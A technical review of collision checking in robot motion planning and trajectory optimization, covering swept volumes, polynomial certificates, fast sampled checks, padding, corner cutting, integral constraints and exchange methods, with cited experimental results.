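Another approach computes the *swept volume* of a motion, which is all the space the robot passes through. If no obstacle reaches into it, the motion is safe. A planner can also enclose the swept volume in a simpler shape. *MR-SPITE* (2026) uses a hierarchy of such shapes, which lets a planner for several robots clear many poses at once.

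The result is only as reliable as the volume. *Serialized Red-Green-Gray* (2026) represents each motion by poses a small distance apart and takes the union of the robot's shapes at those poses. On its own, this union leaves out slivers of space that the robot crosses between poses. Enclosing shapes instead include space that the object doesn't occupy. *Quick Heuristic Validation of Edges in Dynamic Roadmap Graphs* (2026) puts obstacles in boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and performs poorly when the obstacles are thin. For example, a 1 m rod leaning at 45 degrees needs a box about 70 cm wide and 70 cm high, nearly all of it empty.

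Amice and colleagues use algebra instead of volumes. Their method works as follows:

1. Describe the robot and the obstacles as convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents. Two such shapes are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them.
2. Let the plane move with the robot. Its position and tilt are polynomials in t, which runs from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end.
3. Replace each joint angle θ by τ = tan(θ/2). Then cos θ = (1 − τ²)/(1 + τ²) and sin θ = 2τ/(1 + τ²), so no sines or cosines remain. If τ is a polynomial in t, the statement "this corner stays on its side of the plane" becomes p(t) ≥ 0 for some polynomial p.
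4. Search for a plane, and for a way of writing each p, that makes it obvious that p can't be negative.

The last step relies on the fact that a square is never negative. For example, the polynomial p(t) = t² − t + 0.3 is 0.3 at both ends of the motion. It equals (t − 0.5)² + 0.05, so it is positive everywhere, and proving this doesn't require testing any values of t. The polynomial t² − t + 0.2 is also positive at both ends, but it equals (t − 0.5)² − 0.05, which is negative in the middle.

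A polynomial of even degree is non-negative from 0 to 1 exactly when it equals λ(t) + t(1 − t)ν(t), where λ and ν are sums of squares. A similar formula covers odd degrees. The theorem also bounds the degrees needed for λ and ν, so a computer can search for them efficiently. Once found, they form a *certificate*, or proof, that the two shapes stay apart during the whole motion. The user has to choose the degree of the moving plane. If it is too low, the method, like any conservative check, may fail to certify a safe motion.

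### How often did the sampled check fail?

Amice and colleagues tried this on a pair of arms with 12 joints in all, reaching into a shelf. They grew an RRT in the usual way, sampling 100 intermediate poses on each motion, and then tried to certify all 105 motions in the tree. They certified 31. They then tested 100,000 poses on each of the other 74 and found collisions in 72. For the last two, which involved very large movements, they found neither a certificate nor a collision.

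More than two-thirds of the motions in the tree contained a collision, even though each had been checked at 100 sampled points. The figure is from a single tree in a scene the team chose because it was cramped, and some of the collisions may have been slight. The share would be much lower in an open room. But robots often work in shelves and bins, and 100 samples per motion is not unusually coarse.

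On a laptop, certifying one motion took 0.3 seconds on average. Certifying the final path took 1.2 seconds, and the whole tree took 31.5 seconds. In a second experiment, a single arm reached into a pair of shelves along two smooth paths. The paths differed by at most 20 mm, but one touched the shelves in two of its 30 pieces. The method certified all 30 pieces of the safe path in 9 seconds and rejected only the two colliding pieces of the other.

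Amice and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still too slow to replace sampled checks inside a planner, although skipping pairs of objects that are far apart would speed it up. The method also requires the planner to use τ instead of the joint angles, and τ distorts distances badly when a joint is close to half a turn from its zero position.

### The case for fast sampled checks

*Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) presents VAMP, a planner that makes sampled checks much faster. VAMP tests eight poses for collision at once, using instructions, available on nearly any modern processor, that carry out the same calculation on eight numbers together. It also represents the robot as spheres, so testing whether two spheres overlap only requires comparing the distance between their centres with the sum of their radii.

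VAMP tests poses in batches of eight, spread along the motion. If a motion has 80 poses, VAMP first tests numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70, then 1, 11, 21 up to 71. When one pose hits an obstacle, its neighbours tend to hit it too, so a spread-out batch finds a collision sooner. For a seven-joint arm called the Panda, the median time to plan a complete path was 40 microseconds. The order makes no difference to a motion that passes, because VAMP still tests the same 80 poses and nothing between them.

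Graphics processors can test many more poses at once. In the planner that Huang, Jadhav and colleagues (2025), in *pRRTC*, describe, each pose on a motion gets its own thread of computation, so the program tests a motion of 32 poses with 32 threads. They compared its average planning time with VAMP's on the same problems:

| Robot | Joints | VAMP (ms) | pRRTC (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 7 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
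| Fetch | 8 | 13.85 | 4.23 |
| Baxter | 14 | 16.53 | 10.75 |

pRRTC's speed advantage over VAMP grows as the steps get finer. On a hard task, reaching into a cage, it was six times as fast at 512 samples per unit of configuration space. If the unit is one radian of a single joint, the hand of a 1 m arm moves about 2 mm between samples at that density.

*VAMP-MR* (Huang, Gao and Li, 2026) extends VAMP to several arms in one workspace. On a laptop, it tested one combined pose of two or four arms in 9 to 15 microseconds and a whole motion in 14 to 36 microseconds, up to 148 times faster than a widely used collision checker. In the most crowded scene, most of the random test motions collided, and a test ends early when it finds a collision. *MR. POP* (2026), another planner for several robots, first tests each pose with a few large spheres and uses small ones only where the large ones overlap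 something. *RoboGPU* (2026) proposes special hardware for collision tests and reports a speed 13.3 times that of ordinary graphics-processor code.

Fast planning also has safety benefits. A robot that plans in under a millisecond can plan again as soon as someone moves a box. A certificate, by contrast, relies on the computer knowing exactly where the box is and the arm following its path exactly. If a camera misjudges the box's position by 2 cm, the arm may hit the box even on a certified path.

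Users give up any guarantee about the poses in between. The VAMP-MR experiments used steps of 0.1 radians, summed over an arm's joints, so the hand of a 1 m arm can move up to 10 cm between tests. Finer steps help, but they reduce the speed advantage. Amice and colleagues needed 100,000 poses per motion to confirm their collisions. At 9 microseconds for each batch of eight, that many poses would take about 0.11 seconds. The certificate took 0.3 seconds but, unlike the samples, is a proof.

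### Is padding enough?

A common suggestion is to make the robot or the obstacles a little larger in the computer's model. Baginski's *Efficient Dynamic Collision Detection using Expanded Geometry Models* shows how to do this rigorously. If no point of the robot moves more than ℓ between two samples, expanding the robot by ℓ/2 covers the whole motion, with the same factor of one half as in the speed margin. For the 1 m arm with steps of 0.05 radians, the expansion is 2.5 cm at the hand and much less near the shoulder.

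Guessing how much padding to add is less reliable. In the example with the fingertip and the rod, adding 5 mm to each side of the rod reduces the misses from 40% to 20%. Adding 1 cm catches every head-on crossing, but the check can still miss the fingertip grazing the rod's end. In the robotics forum question *Robot arm colliding with workcell*, a MoveIt user reported that about half of the planned paths went through a thin post beside the robot, and that making the posts slightly larger hadn't helped. Changing the step size had made no visible difference either, so the set-up may have been faulty.

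Padding does little harm in an open room, but it can make tight tasks impossible. In the two-shelf experiment, the safe path had at most about 20 mm of clearance where the bad path touched the shelf, so 25 mm of padding would probably rule out both. Combining padding with fine steps avoids this problem. At 512 samples per radian, a 1 m arm needs only about 1 mm of padding. A fast sampled check with that padding guarantees that the motion between samples is collision-free, if the padding is calculated from the step size and the spheres that model the robot cover its whole surface.

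To find a path with less clearance than that, a planner can use a fast sampled check and certify only the resulting path. Amice and colleagues did much the same, growing their tree until it contained a path they could certify. But with so many colliding motions in the tree, a planner may have to propose several paths before one passes.

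## Why does an optimizer land between the samples without looking for them?

An RRT proposes its motions at random, so an undetected collision between two samples is bad luck. A trajectory optimizer starts with a rough path and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a quantity such as travel time, fuel use or length. If it checks for collisions only at certain instants, these adjustments predictably lead to violations between those instants.

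### Fewer constraints, lower cost

Let x be a whole trajectory, J(x) its cost and h(x, t) its clearance at time t. The planner should solve this problem:

minimize J(x) subject to h(x, t) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T

This is a *semi-infinite program*. The optimizer adjusts finitely many numbers to shape the trajectory, but it must satisfy a constraint at each of infinitely many instants. Standard solvers accept only a finite list of constraints, so most planners enforce the constraint only at N instants, called nodes. Coulaud and Campion, in *Improving Trajectory Constraints Processing in some Optimal Control Algorithms*, describe how the software package Nonlinear Trajectory Generation does this, and point out that the trajectory may violate the constraint between two nodes.

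A trajectory that is safe at every instant is also safe at the N nodes. Checking only the nodes therefore lets the optimizer choose from all the safe trajectories plus those that break the rule only between nodes. Let F be the lowest objective value under the full rule and S the lowest under the sampled one. Adding options can't make the best one worse, so S ≤ F.

If S is strictly less than F, every optimal solution of the sampled problem is unsafe. The proof takes two lines:

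1. Suppose an optimal solution x, with cost S, obeyed the rule at every instant. It would then be a valid solution of the full problem, so its cost would be at least F.
2. That contradicts S < F. So x breaks the rule at some instant, and this can't be a node, because x passes at all of them.

The same reasoning applies to any trajectory that passes the safety checks at the nodes and costs less than F, even if it isn't optimal. This matters because many solvers find only a *local* optimum, which is better than similar trajectories but not necessarily the best overall.

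The proof doesn't depend on what the optimizer knows or represents, so the optimizer can land between the samples without intending to. If the obstacle is nowhere near the route the optimizer would take without it, the constraint doesn't bind, S equals F, and the proof doesn't establish a violation. Even when S is less than F, the proof doesn't show how deep the violation is or how long it lasts.

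*Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (Elango, Luo and colleagues, 2024) solves three problems with the rules enforced only at the nodes, solves them again with the rules also enforced between nodes, and compares the two costs.

| Problem | Cost, nodes only | Cost, whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 5.06 | 47.91 |
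| Landing a rocket that can tilt | 170.1 kg | 180.5 kg |
| Landing a rocket treated as a point | 351 kg | 352.4 kg |

In each case, the lower-cost trajectory broke a rule between nodes. In the obstacle problem, the rule was a less obvious one, the vehicle's minimum acceleration, and the node-only solution avoided most of its cost by going below that minimum. The last problem is the cleanest test because it is convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall. In the other two, the solver may have settled on different local optima, which could account for part of the difference in cost.

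### The shortest path around a disc

Suppose a robot, small enough to treat as a point, has to get past a disc of radius 1 m by the shortest route. Its path consists of straight pieces up to 0.5 m long, and the planner tests only the nodes where the pieces meet. The optimizer pulls the path tight until the nodes lie on the edge of the disc. Each straight piece between them then cuts into the disc, to a depth of

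1 − √(1² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.032 m

or 3.2 cm. Each piece is about 5 mm shorter than the arc it replaces, and this is the saving that draws the path inwards. With nodes 0.25 m apart, the depth is 0.8 cm, a quarter as much. For a disc of radius R and nodes a distance c apart, it is roughly c²/(8R), which is the curvature margin MD²/8 for a point moving round a circle.

If the disc's radius shrinks to 0.2 m, the disc is 0.4 m across, which is less than the distance between nodes. One node can then sit 5 cm in front of the disc and the next 5 cm behind it, with the path going straight through the centre. The planner records a clearance of 5 cm at both nodes, and the path is as short as it would be if the disc weren't there.

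If the nodes fell at random along that line, one would land in the disc 80% of the time. But an optimizer can move the nodes along the path by changing the robot's speed. If the robot starts 1.2 m from the disc's centre, a first step of 45 cm followed by steps of 50 cm puts the disc exactly between two nodes.

The solver's corrections can produce this arrangement. A typical solver moves a colliding node in the direction in which clearance grows fastest. If the path runs straight through the disc's centre, this moves nodes in the front half back along the path and nodes in the back half forward. The nodes end up outside the disc, but the path between them still crosses it in the same place. A solver that starts with a path well to one side may never find this shortcut, because it would first have to move nodes through the disc.

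*ART-TEB* (2025) describes a related problem with the timed elastic band, a planner for mobile robots. Its waypoints tend to be dense in open space and sparse near obstacles. When two positions for a waypoint are equally far from an obstacle, the optimizer may choose the one that gives a shorter path, even if that path collides.

### Why crossing quickly is cheaper

Some planners add a penalty to the objective for every sample inside or near an obstacle, rather than forbidding collisions outright. If the samples are evenly spaced in time, the optimizer can reduce this penalty by speeding up.

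Suppose an obstacle is 0.6 m wide, the planner takes a sample every 0.1 seconds, and each sample inside the obstacle adds one penalty point. At 1 m/s, the robot moves 0.1 m between samples and gets six points. At 3 m/s, it gets two points on the same route. Finer sampling doesn't remove this incentive to speed up, because at 3 m/s the robot spends a third as long inside the obstacle. At 7 m/s, the robot moves 0.7 m between samples, and the penalty can fall to zero.

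Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell, in *CHOMP*, identified this problem and corrected it in their planner of the same name, which they tested on a robot arm and a four-legged robot. They multiply the penalty c at each moment by the speed of the part of the robot concerned:

∫ c(x(t)) · |x′(t)| dt

Speed multiplied by time is distance, so this adds up the penalty per metre travelled instead of per second. In the example, six samples at 1 m/s and two samples at 3 m/s both give 0.6. The correction also changes how the planner repairs a collision. It pushes each point of the robot at right angles to its motion, which moves the path aside instead of just speeding up the robot.

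CHOMP still evaluates c only at waypoints. In its discrete version, the penalty for each segment is the average of c at its two ends, multiplied by the segment's length. The penalty begins at a chosen distance outside the obstacle, which acts as a soft margin. With a distance of 10 cm and the 0.2 m disc, the path through the centre gets about a fifth of its true penalty when the waypoints are 50 cm apart, and none when they are 60 cm apart. Weighting by length removes the incentive to speed through the obstacle, but a long enough step can still cross it without a penalty.

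### Cutting corners

Planners based on *mixed-integer linear programming* have had the same problem since their early days. They use only linear formulas, but some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. For a building with straight walls, these variables record which wall the vehicle is outside of at each time step. The method can find the best solution overall, so the planner won't miss an unsafe shortcut by getting stuck at a local optimum.

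Suppose the vehicle is south of a building at one step and east of it at the next. Both positions pass the check, but the straight line between them can go through the building's south-east corner. If the corner is a right angle and the two positions are a distance c apart, the line can pass up to c/2 inside it. Halving the step halves this depth, which is a smaller improvement than for the disc because a sharp corner has no finite curvature.

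*Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) traces the attempts to fix this. Early planners used small steps and enlarged the obstacles, but small steps made the problem slow to solve and large ones required a lot of padding. In one of the paper's own simulations, a delivery vehicle moves at up to 10 m/s and the planner sets its position every 2 seconds, so one step can cover 20 m. A step that long could pass 10 m inside a corner, and preventing that with padding alone would take about 7 m on every side of a large building.

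The standard fix comes from *Inter-sample avoidance in trajectory optimizers using mixed-integer linear programming* (Richards and Turnbull, 2015). It requires any two consecutive positions to be outside the *same* wall of the building. If the wall is extended indefinitely, the area outside it is a half-plane, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The vehicle therefore can't touch the building between steps. The drawback is that, to get from the south side to the east side, the vehicle has to detour to a position both south and east of the building, which may take an extra time step. Other planners assign each whole piece of the path to an obstacle-free region chosen in advance.

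Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira relax the shared-wall rule by letting the vehicle start outside one wall and finish outside another, provided that some point on the line between the two positions is outside both walls. That point splits the line into two parts, each entirely outside one wall. One version of the rule tries five evenly spaced points and rejects the motion if none qualifies. This use of sampling is conservative because the rejected motion may be safe. The newer version lets the optimizer search for the point anywhere on the line.

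They compared the three rules in 400 random scenes with four to six obstacles. The cost combines travel time and acceleration.

| Rule | Average cost | Average computing time (s) | Longest computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wall | 5.32 | 2.61 | 32.4 |
| Five intermediate points | 4.59 | 14.77 | 482.6 |
| Any intermediate point | 4.44 | 18.94 | 276.5 |

All three rules keep the vehicle out of the obstacles, and the looser ones allow routes with a lower objective value. But according to Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, only the same-wall rule is fast enough for a vehicle that has to replan repeatedly as it drives.

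### How often do published planners cut through?

In *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP*, Shi (2026) measured violations in 820 simulated parking problems: 200 each of perpendicular, parallel and angled parking, 200 cluttered yards, and 20 cases from an existing benchmark. Shi gave several planners the same car model and the same rough starting path. A separate program then checked each result at 20 points in every time step.

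One of the planners, OBCA, models the car as an exact rectangle and keeps it a minimum distance from nearby obstacles, but only at the nodes. With a minimum distance of 2 cm, 345 of the 820 trajectories (42%) went through an obstacle. Angled parking was worst, with one success in 200 attempts and at least 196 failures explained by collisions. Raising the minimum distance to 10 cm reduced the total number of trajectories that went through an obstacle to 76 (9%).

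Shi explains that planners try to minimize parking time, which drives the car up against the obstacles. The time steps are also long, starting at 0.4 seconds, although the optimizer can rescale them. A car at its top speed of 2.5 m/s covers 1 m in 0.4 seconds. A point rounding a right-angled corner in 1 m steps can cut 50 cm into it, so 10 cm of clearance isn't always enough.

A second planner gives each corner of the car its own safe box at every node, and 16 of its trajectories went through an obstacle. Some of those collisions may have happened because the planner doesn't constrain the sides of the car between the corners, rather than because of the time between nodes. A sharp object could poke into a door while all four corners stay in their boxes.

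Shi wrote all these versions while developing a competing planner, so the original software might perform somewhat differently. Shi's planner, which also constrains the motion between nodes, solved 818 cases and had no detected collisions.

The same gap exists in planners based on *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a trajectory remains. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) presents one that minimizes a cost while keeping the robot clear of obstacles "for all t", where t counts time steps from 1 to T. The planner therefore solves the sampled problem, and the relaxation argument applies. While denoising, it also moves trajectories that violate the constraints back into the safe set, but that set also constrains only the positions at the time steps.

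It is less clear how often diffusion planners collide between steps. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) compared its own planner, which enforces its constraints at every instant, with six others, most of them diffusion-based. On one map with 12 robots, its planner solved eight of ten problems, and the other six solved none. These results count failures of every kind, though, not just collisions between steps. For example, one of the six failed on every map because its penalty pushed the robots into the edge of the arena.

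Amiri and colleagues also tested planners that check one path and return another. They took paths from standard planners, including RRT-Connect, fitted a smooth curve to each and checked for collisions at every instant along the curve. With eight robots, these planners produced a collision-free curve in at most two of five runs, and with 16 or more robots they never did.

### Does a fine grid make violations unlikely?

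People who use sampled constraints often argue that a fine grid makes a violation between the samples improbable. In *Generating Continuous Motion and Force Plans in Real-Time for Legged Mobile Manipulation*, Ewen, Sleiman and colleagues (2021) plan motions for a four-legged robot with an arm. They build each motion from smooth polynomial pieces and enforce the constraints, including one that keeps the robot from tipping over, at six evenly spaced instants in each piece. They consider this fine enough that a violation between the samples is "unlikely".

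That would be a reasonable conclusion about paths chosen at random. The gripper from the first example has an acceleration of at most 4 m/s² and is sampled every tenth of a second, so if every sample passes, it can be at most 5 mm inside the glass between them. The check can therefore miss a collision only when the path's lowest clearance is between −5 mm and zero. If that clearance is equally likely to be anything from −50 to +50 cm, 0.5% of paths fall in this range. Sampling twice as often reduces this to about 0.13%.

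An optimizer doesn't draw its paths from that range. If moving closer to the glass saves time, it pushes the path to the limit at the nodes, which puts the path in the glass between them, however small the 0.5% was. Sampling twice as often makes the violations a quarter as deep but doesn't make them rare.

Another of Shi's experiments shows this difference. Shi changed OBCA so that the straight line between a corner's positions at two nodes was always safe. Only the bend in the corner's actual path could cause a collision. The minimum distance was 1 mm, and 250 random cases gave these results:

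| Time between nodes | Trajectories with a collision | Deepest collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 151 of 249 (61%) | 6.52 cm |
| 0.4 s | 88 of 247 (36%) | 0.69 cm |

Halving the step reduced the depth of the deepest collision to about a ninth, but more than a third of the trajectories still collided. Adding a margin calculated from the car's speed and steering eliminated the detected collisions and raised the median parking time by less than 0.1%.

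Violations are much rarer when the constraints seldom bind. Shi's own planner keeps the car inside obstacle-free corridors and rarely takes it right up to their edges on a turn. When Shi removed both of that planner's safety margins, only 6 of 200 trajectories collided. The low rate depended on how rarely the planner reached those edges as well as on the grid, so a planner that reached them more often could cause more collisions.

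Smooth curves help somewhat in Ewen and colleagues' case, but smoothness alone isn't enough. A fifth-degree polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 at six evenly spaced points can still reach about 3.1 between them. To do so, it has to swing back and forth, which their planner discourages by penalizing acceleration. The protection depends on how large that penalty is compared with what the robot gains by breaking the rule.

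A finer grid also takes longer to solve. Coulaud and Campion estimate that the work in one inner step of a standard solver grows as (n + p)³, where n is the number of adjustable values and p the number of nodes. With 16 values, going from 25 to 100 nodes multiplies this estimate by about 23. *Constraint-Aware Mesh Refinement Method by Reachability Set Envelope of Curvature Bounded Paths* (2024) therefore adds nodes only where a bound on the path shows a possible violation.

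Moving obstacles require still more nodes. In one of Elango and colleagues' problems, obstacles moved periodically, and the nodes were too far apart to capture their motion. The method that checked constraints only at the nodes gave no physically meaningful solution.

The argument for fine grids is stronger if it is about how deep the violations are. In *Real-Time Quad-Rotor Path Planning Using Convex Optimization and Compound State-Triggered Constraints* (2019), violations shrank as nodes were added to the path of a drone flying through hoops. Once violations are shallow enough, the clearance a vehicle already needs for steering errors may cover them. In Shi's simulations of a car following its planned path, 2 cm of clearance wasn't enough for realistic errors, so a sensible user of the 0.4-second plans would already leave more than the 0.69 cm those plans needed. But the 0.69 cm figure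 applies only after the straight lines between nodes have been made safe. With ordinary OBCA, which allows corner-cutting, even 10 cm was too little in 76 cases.

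## How can a trajectory optimizer be held to its constraints at every instant?

A finer grid makes violations shallower but still leaves the time between nodes unchecked. Five other methods change what the optimizer tests. One adds test instants wherever the last solution violated a constraint. The other four each cover a whole time interval, using a swept shape, an integral, a speed bound or a bound on a polynomial. Each of the five methods offers a guarantee that depends on an assumption that can fail.

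### Adding the worst instant and solving again

*Exchange methods* keep a list of instants at which the optimizer enforces the constraint, and let the list grow. The classic version, which Blankenship and Falk published in 1976, is a loop:

1. Solve the problem with the constraint enforced only at the instants on the list.
2. Search the whole trajectory for the instant with the deepest violation.
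3. Stop if that violation is within a tolerance. Otherwise, add the instant to the list and solve again.

For example, a robot hand has one second to move across a table and over a rounded hump. Its height at time t is 4at(1 − t), and the optimizer minimizes the peak height, a. The height of the surface beneath the hand is 10 − 250(t − 0.3)² centimetres between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds and zero the rest of the time. The list of times to check starts with 0, 0.5 and 1 second, when the hand isn't above the hump.

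| | Instant added (s) | Peak height a (cm) | Deepest violation | Time of violation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | – | 0 | 10 cm | 0.300 |
| After round 1 | 0.300 | 11.90 | 4.5 mm | 0.253 |
| After round 2 | 0.253 | 12.498 | 0.02 mm | 0.250 |

The best safe path peaks at 12.5 cm and touches the hump at 0.25 seconds. Two rounds bring the optimizer's path very close to it, but always from the unsafe side, because a problem with a finite list of constraints is a relaxation of the full one. A user who needs a safe path can demand 0.1 mm of extra clearance and stop when the path violates this stricter rule by less than 0.1 mm.

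The weak point is the search for the worst instant. A formula finds it for the hump, but an arm among shelves can have many dips in clearance, and programs usually look for the lowest by sampling. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Feasible Semi-Infinite Program Under Collision Constraints via Subdivision*, built an exchange method that searched at intervals of 0.001. They put a simulated drone in a cage of metal bars and gave it a target outside. The drone got out, and they explain that it would do so however short the interval. They had set no speed limit in this comparison, so the optimizer could make the drone fast enough to cross the bars between two samples. With a top speed of 10 m/s, the drone could have moved only 1 cm in a thousandth of a second, and the search would have caught the collision.

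They also tried the cage on RRT-Star, a version of the RRT that keeps improving its path. The drone escaped in all ten runs with a checking interval of 0.1, in seven at 0.05, in two at 0.025 and in none at 0.0125. A finer interval solved the problem because RRT-Star proposes motions at random and gains nothing by speeding up.

*Mesh refinement* is similar. After each solution, the program looks for places where the trajectory is inaccurate or breaks a constraint, adds nodes there and solves again. An exchange method adds only a constraint, while a new node also adds adjustable values, so the trajectory can bend more sharply where necessary. However, the problem grows with every round. Elango and colleagues point out that most of these programs measure the violation between nodes only after solving, instead of limiting it in the problem itself.

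### Wrapping two poses in one shape

TrajOpt, a planner that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2013, tests the space between two nodes directly. It takes the shape of each robot link at two successive poses and computes their *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. This hull must stay a set distance from every obstacle. A thin post between the two poses is inside the hull, so the planner detects it.

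If a convex link slides without turning, every point on it moves in a straight line, and the hull is exactly the space the link sweeps through. The test then misses no collisions between steps and rejects no collision-free motion. It also needs only one distance calculation for each link, obstacle and step, about as many as a test at the nodes alone.

When a link turns, its points move along arcs that can bulge out of the hull. For a point at distance r from the joint and a turn of φ radians, the arc departs from the straight line by

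r(1 − cos(φ/2)), which is at most rφ²/8

The tip of a 1 m arm strays up to about 3.1 cm from the straight line between samples if the shoulder turns 0.5 radians in one step, and 1.2 mm if it turns 0.1. For a single joint, adding rφ²/8 to the required distance covers this deviation. With several joints, the margin has to account for every joint between the base and the link, because a hand that keeps the same orientation still moves along an arc when the shoulder turns.

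The hull can also be too big. If a thin rod makes a quarter turn about its middle, the hull of its first and last positions is a square with those positions as its diagonals. The rod passes through only two of the four triangles between the diagonals. An obstacle in either of the other two would make the planner reject a safe motion. Shorter steps reduce both errors.

### Adding up the violation

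Elango and colleagues measure the total violation along the trajectory and require it to be zero. At each instant, max(0, −h) is the amount by which the clearance h is below zero. They square it and integrate over the whole trajectory:

∫ max(0, −h(x, t))² dt = 0

The integrand is never negative, so a safe stretch can't cancel out an unsafe one. *Sequential Convex Programming with Filtering-Based Warm-Starting for Continuous-Time Multiagent Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization* (2025), which applies the method to teams of drones, describes the guarantee as holding "almost everywhere over time", because an integral can't detect a violation at a single instant. But the distance between two drones changes continuously, so if it is too small at one instant, it is also too small for a short time around it, and the integral detects that. For distances, the guarantee therefore holds at every instant.

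The optimizer already integrates the vehicle's velocity to compute its position. It can integrate the violation in the same way, using an extra state y that starts at zero and grows at the rate max(0, −h)². The optimizer then requires y to have the same value at each node as at the previous one. Violations of several rules can be added to the same y, so the number of these constraints doesn't depend on the number of obstacles. Variants of this idea date from the 1960s, according to Elango and colleagues, who combined it with a modern solver and worked out how much violation can remain.

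### Why the total can't be exactly zero

The square makes the growth rate of y smooth, which a solver that follows slopes needs. But it also means that on a safe trajectory, where y is zero, a tiny change in the steering has no first-order effect on y, so the solver can't use the slopes to identify unsafe changes. The constraint therefore violates the *linear independence constraint qualification*, a condition that the solver's guarantees depend on.

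Suppose the goal is to make x as large as possible subject to x ≤ 0, and the solver minimizes −x + w·max(0, x)², where w is the penalty weight. The minimum is at x = 1/(2w), which violates the constraint for every finite w. Without the square, any weight above 1 would put the minimum at exactly zero.

Elango and colleagues therefore let y grow by a small tolerance ε between nodes. They then bound the depth of any violation that this allows. Let δ be the greatest depth between two nodes, and let ω be the fastest rate at which h can change:

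1. At a time s before or after the deepest point, the violation is still at least δ − ωs, so its square is at least δ² − 2ωδs.
2. This lower bound reaches zero when s = δ/(2ω). The triangle under it has an area of δ³/(4ω).
3. The area can't exceed ε, so δ ≤ (4εω)^(1/3).

The triangle has to fit between the two nodes on at least one side of the deepest point, which it does if ε is small enough.

With ω = 2 m/s and ε = 10⁻⁸ m²·s, the violation is at most 4.3 mm, so adding 4.3 mm to the required clearance makes the trajectory obey the original rule throughout. This margin doesn't depend on the spacing between nodes. For the same h, the speed margin would be 100 mm with nodes a tenth of a second apart, and would grow with the spacing.

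Because of the cube root, making the violation ten times shallower requires an ε a thousand times smaller. If ε is too close to the solver's own numerical error, the original difficulty returns. *Optimization-Based Formation Flight on Libration Point Orbits* (2026), which plans the motion of spacecraft groups, recommends an ε that is numerically significant to the solver but physically negligible. In the obstacle problem that Elango and colleagues studied, values near 10⁻⁴ kept the violation below 1%.

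### What the integral method achieved

In that problem, a vehicle had to travel 56 m past ten elliptical obstacles. The plan used only ten nodes and took 59 milliseconds to compute on average. For a lunar lander that could tilt, the plan used five nodes and took 43 milliseconds. The method also handled the moving obstacles on which the nodes-only version had failed.

Some rules need the integral more than others. In the version with fixed obstacles, where the nodes-only plan broke the minimum acceleration, the magnitude of the vehicle's acceleration had to stay between 0.5 and 6 m/s², and the acceleration changed linearly from one node to the next. Testing the nodes is enough for the upper limit, because the magnitude between two nodes never exceeds the larger of the magnitudes at those nodes. It isn't enough for the lower limit, because a vehicle that accelerates at 0.5 m/s² to the left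 at one node and 0.5 m/s² to the right at the next has zero acceleration at some point in between. *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance* (2025) also notes that a finite number of tests is sometimes sufficient, so a planner can use the integral only for the rules that need it.

For convex problems, such as a Mars landing that treats the rocket as a point, the method can get as close as desired to the best possible solution. Elango and colleagues started it from the nodes-only plan, and removing that plan's violations took only slightly more fuel. For other problems, the solver may converge to a trajectory that still breaks a constraint. The user can then see that y has grown by more than ε and reject the result.

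### Can a violation slip past the integrator?

The proof treats the integral as exact, but a computer has to approximate it. A numerical integrator evaluates the growth rate of y at finitely many instants and combines the results. If a violation starts and ends between two of these instants, every rate the integrator computes is zero, so y doesn't grow and the optimizer accepts the trajectory.

Suppose a very small drone flies at 10 m/s and the integrator evaluates the rate every 0.05 seconds. The drone moves 50 cm between evaluations, so it can fly through a pole 20 cm thick without adding anything to y. Integrators that adjust their own step length can also miss the pole. They typically compare two estimates of the same step and shorten it if the estimates differ. Here both estimates of y are zero, so the integrator would shorten the step only for another reason, such as a sharp turn.

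The integral method is therefore still a sampled check when it runs on a computer, and the relaxation argument applies to the instants that the integrator uses. But these instants take much less computation than nodes because they add no variables or constraints to the optimization problem, so a planner can evaluate the rate every millisecond. If h changes at no more than 2 m/s, an extra 1 mm of clearance covers the time between evaluations.

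In *Continuous-Time Estimation-Aware Optimal Control of Mobile Sensors for Target Tracking*, States, Umashankar and colleagues (2026) say that their version of the integral method satisfies the constraints "within numerical precision". OpenSCvx, an open-source program built around the integral method, can simulate the finished trajectory again and record it every 0.01 time units by default (Hayner, Norris and colleagues, 2026, *OpenSCvx*). A user who tests the constraints on this record would find many violations that were missed before, but could still miss some between the recorded points.

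### Never accepting an unsafe trajectory

Zhang and colleagues developed the exchange method only for comparison. Their own method starts from a safe trajectory and makes sure that every later one is safe too. It divides the time into intervals and tests the midpoint of each. The clearance it needs there is the speed margin, Lx/2 for an interval of length x, where L is an upper bound on how fast the distance to an obstacle can change. The method repeats these steps:

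1. Find a change that lowers the cost plus a penalty, which rises to infinity as the robot approaches an obstacle at any midpoint.
2. Check that, after the change, the clearance at every midpoint is more than Lx/2 plus a small extra amount.
3. If the check fails, make the change smaller and check again.
4. If the change is already very small, split the interval that failed in half and look for a new change.

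Splitting reduces the clearance the check requires, as in the adaptive distance test from motion planning. The small extra amount of clearance lets Zhang and colleagues prove that the splitting eventually ends. Their method can stop after any round with a safe path, whereas an exchange method that runs out of time leaves the user with an unsafe one.

Many optimizers use the penalty −log(d), where d is the distance to the obstacle. This penalty is infinite at the surface, but its integral over time can be finite. For a point that moves at 1 m/s for one second and crosses a thin wall halfway, the integral is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69. An optimizer could accept a penalty of that size in exchange for a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a steeper penalty, whose integral is infinite for any trajectory that touches the obstacle.

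They tested the method on a desktop computer with 32 processor cores:

| Task | Targets reached | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms sharing a workspace | 4 of 4 | 2.2 min in total |
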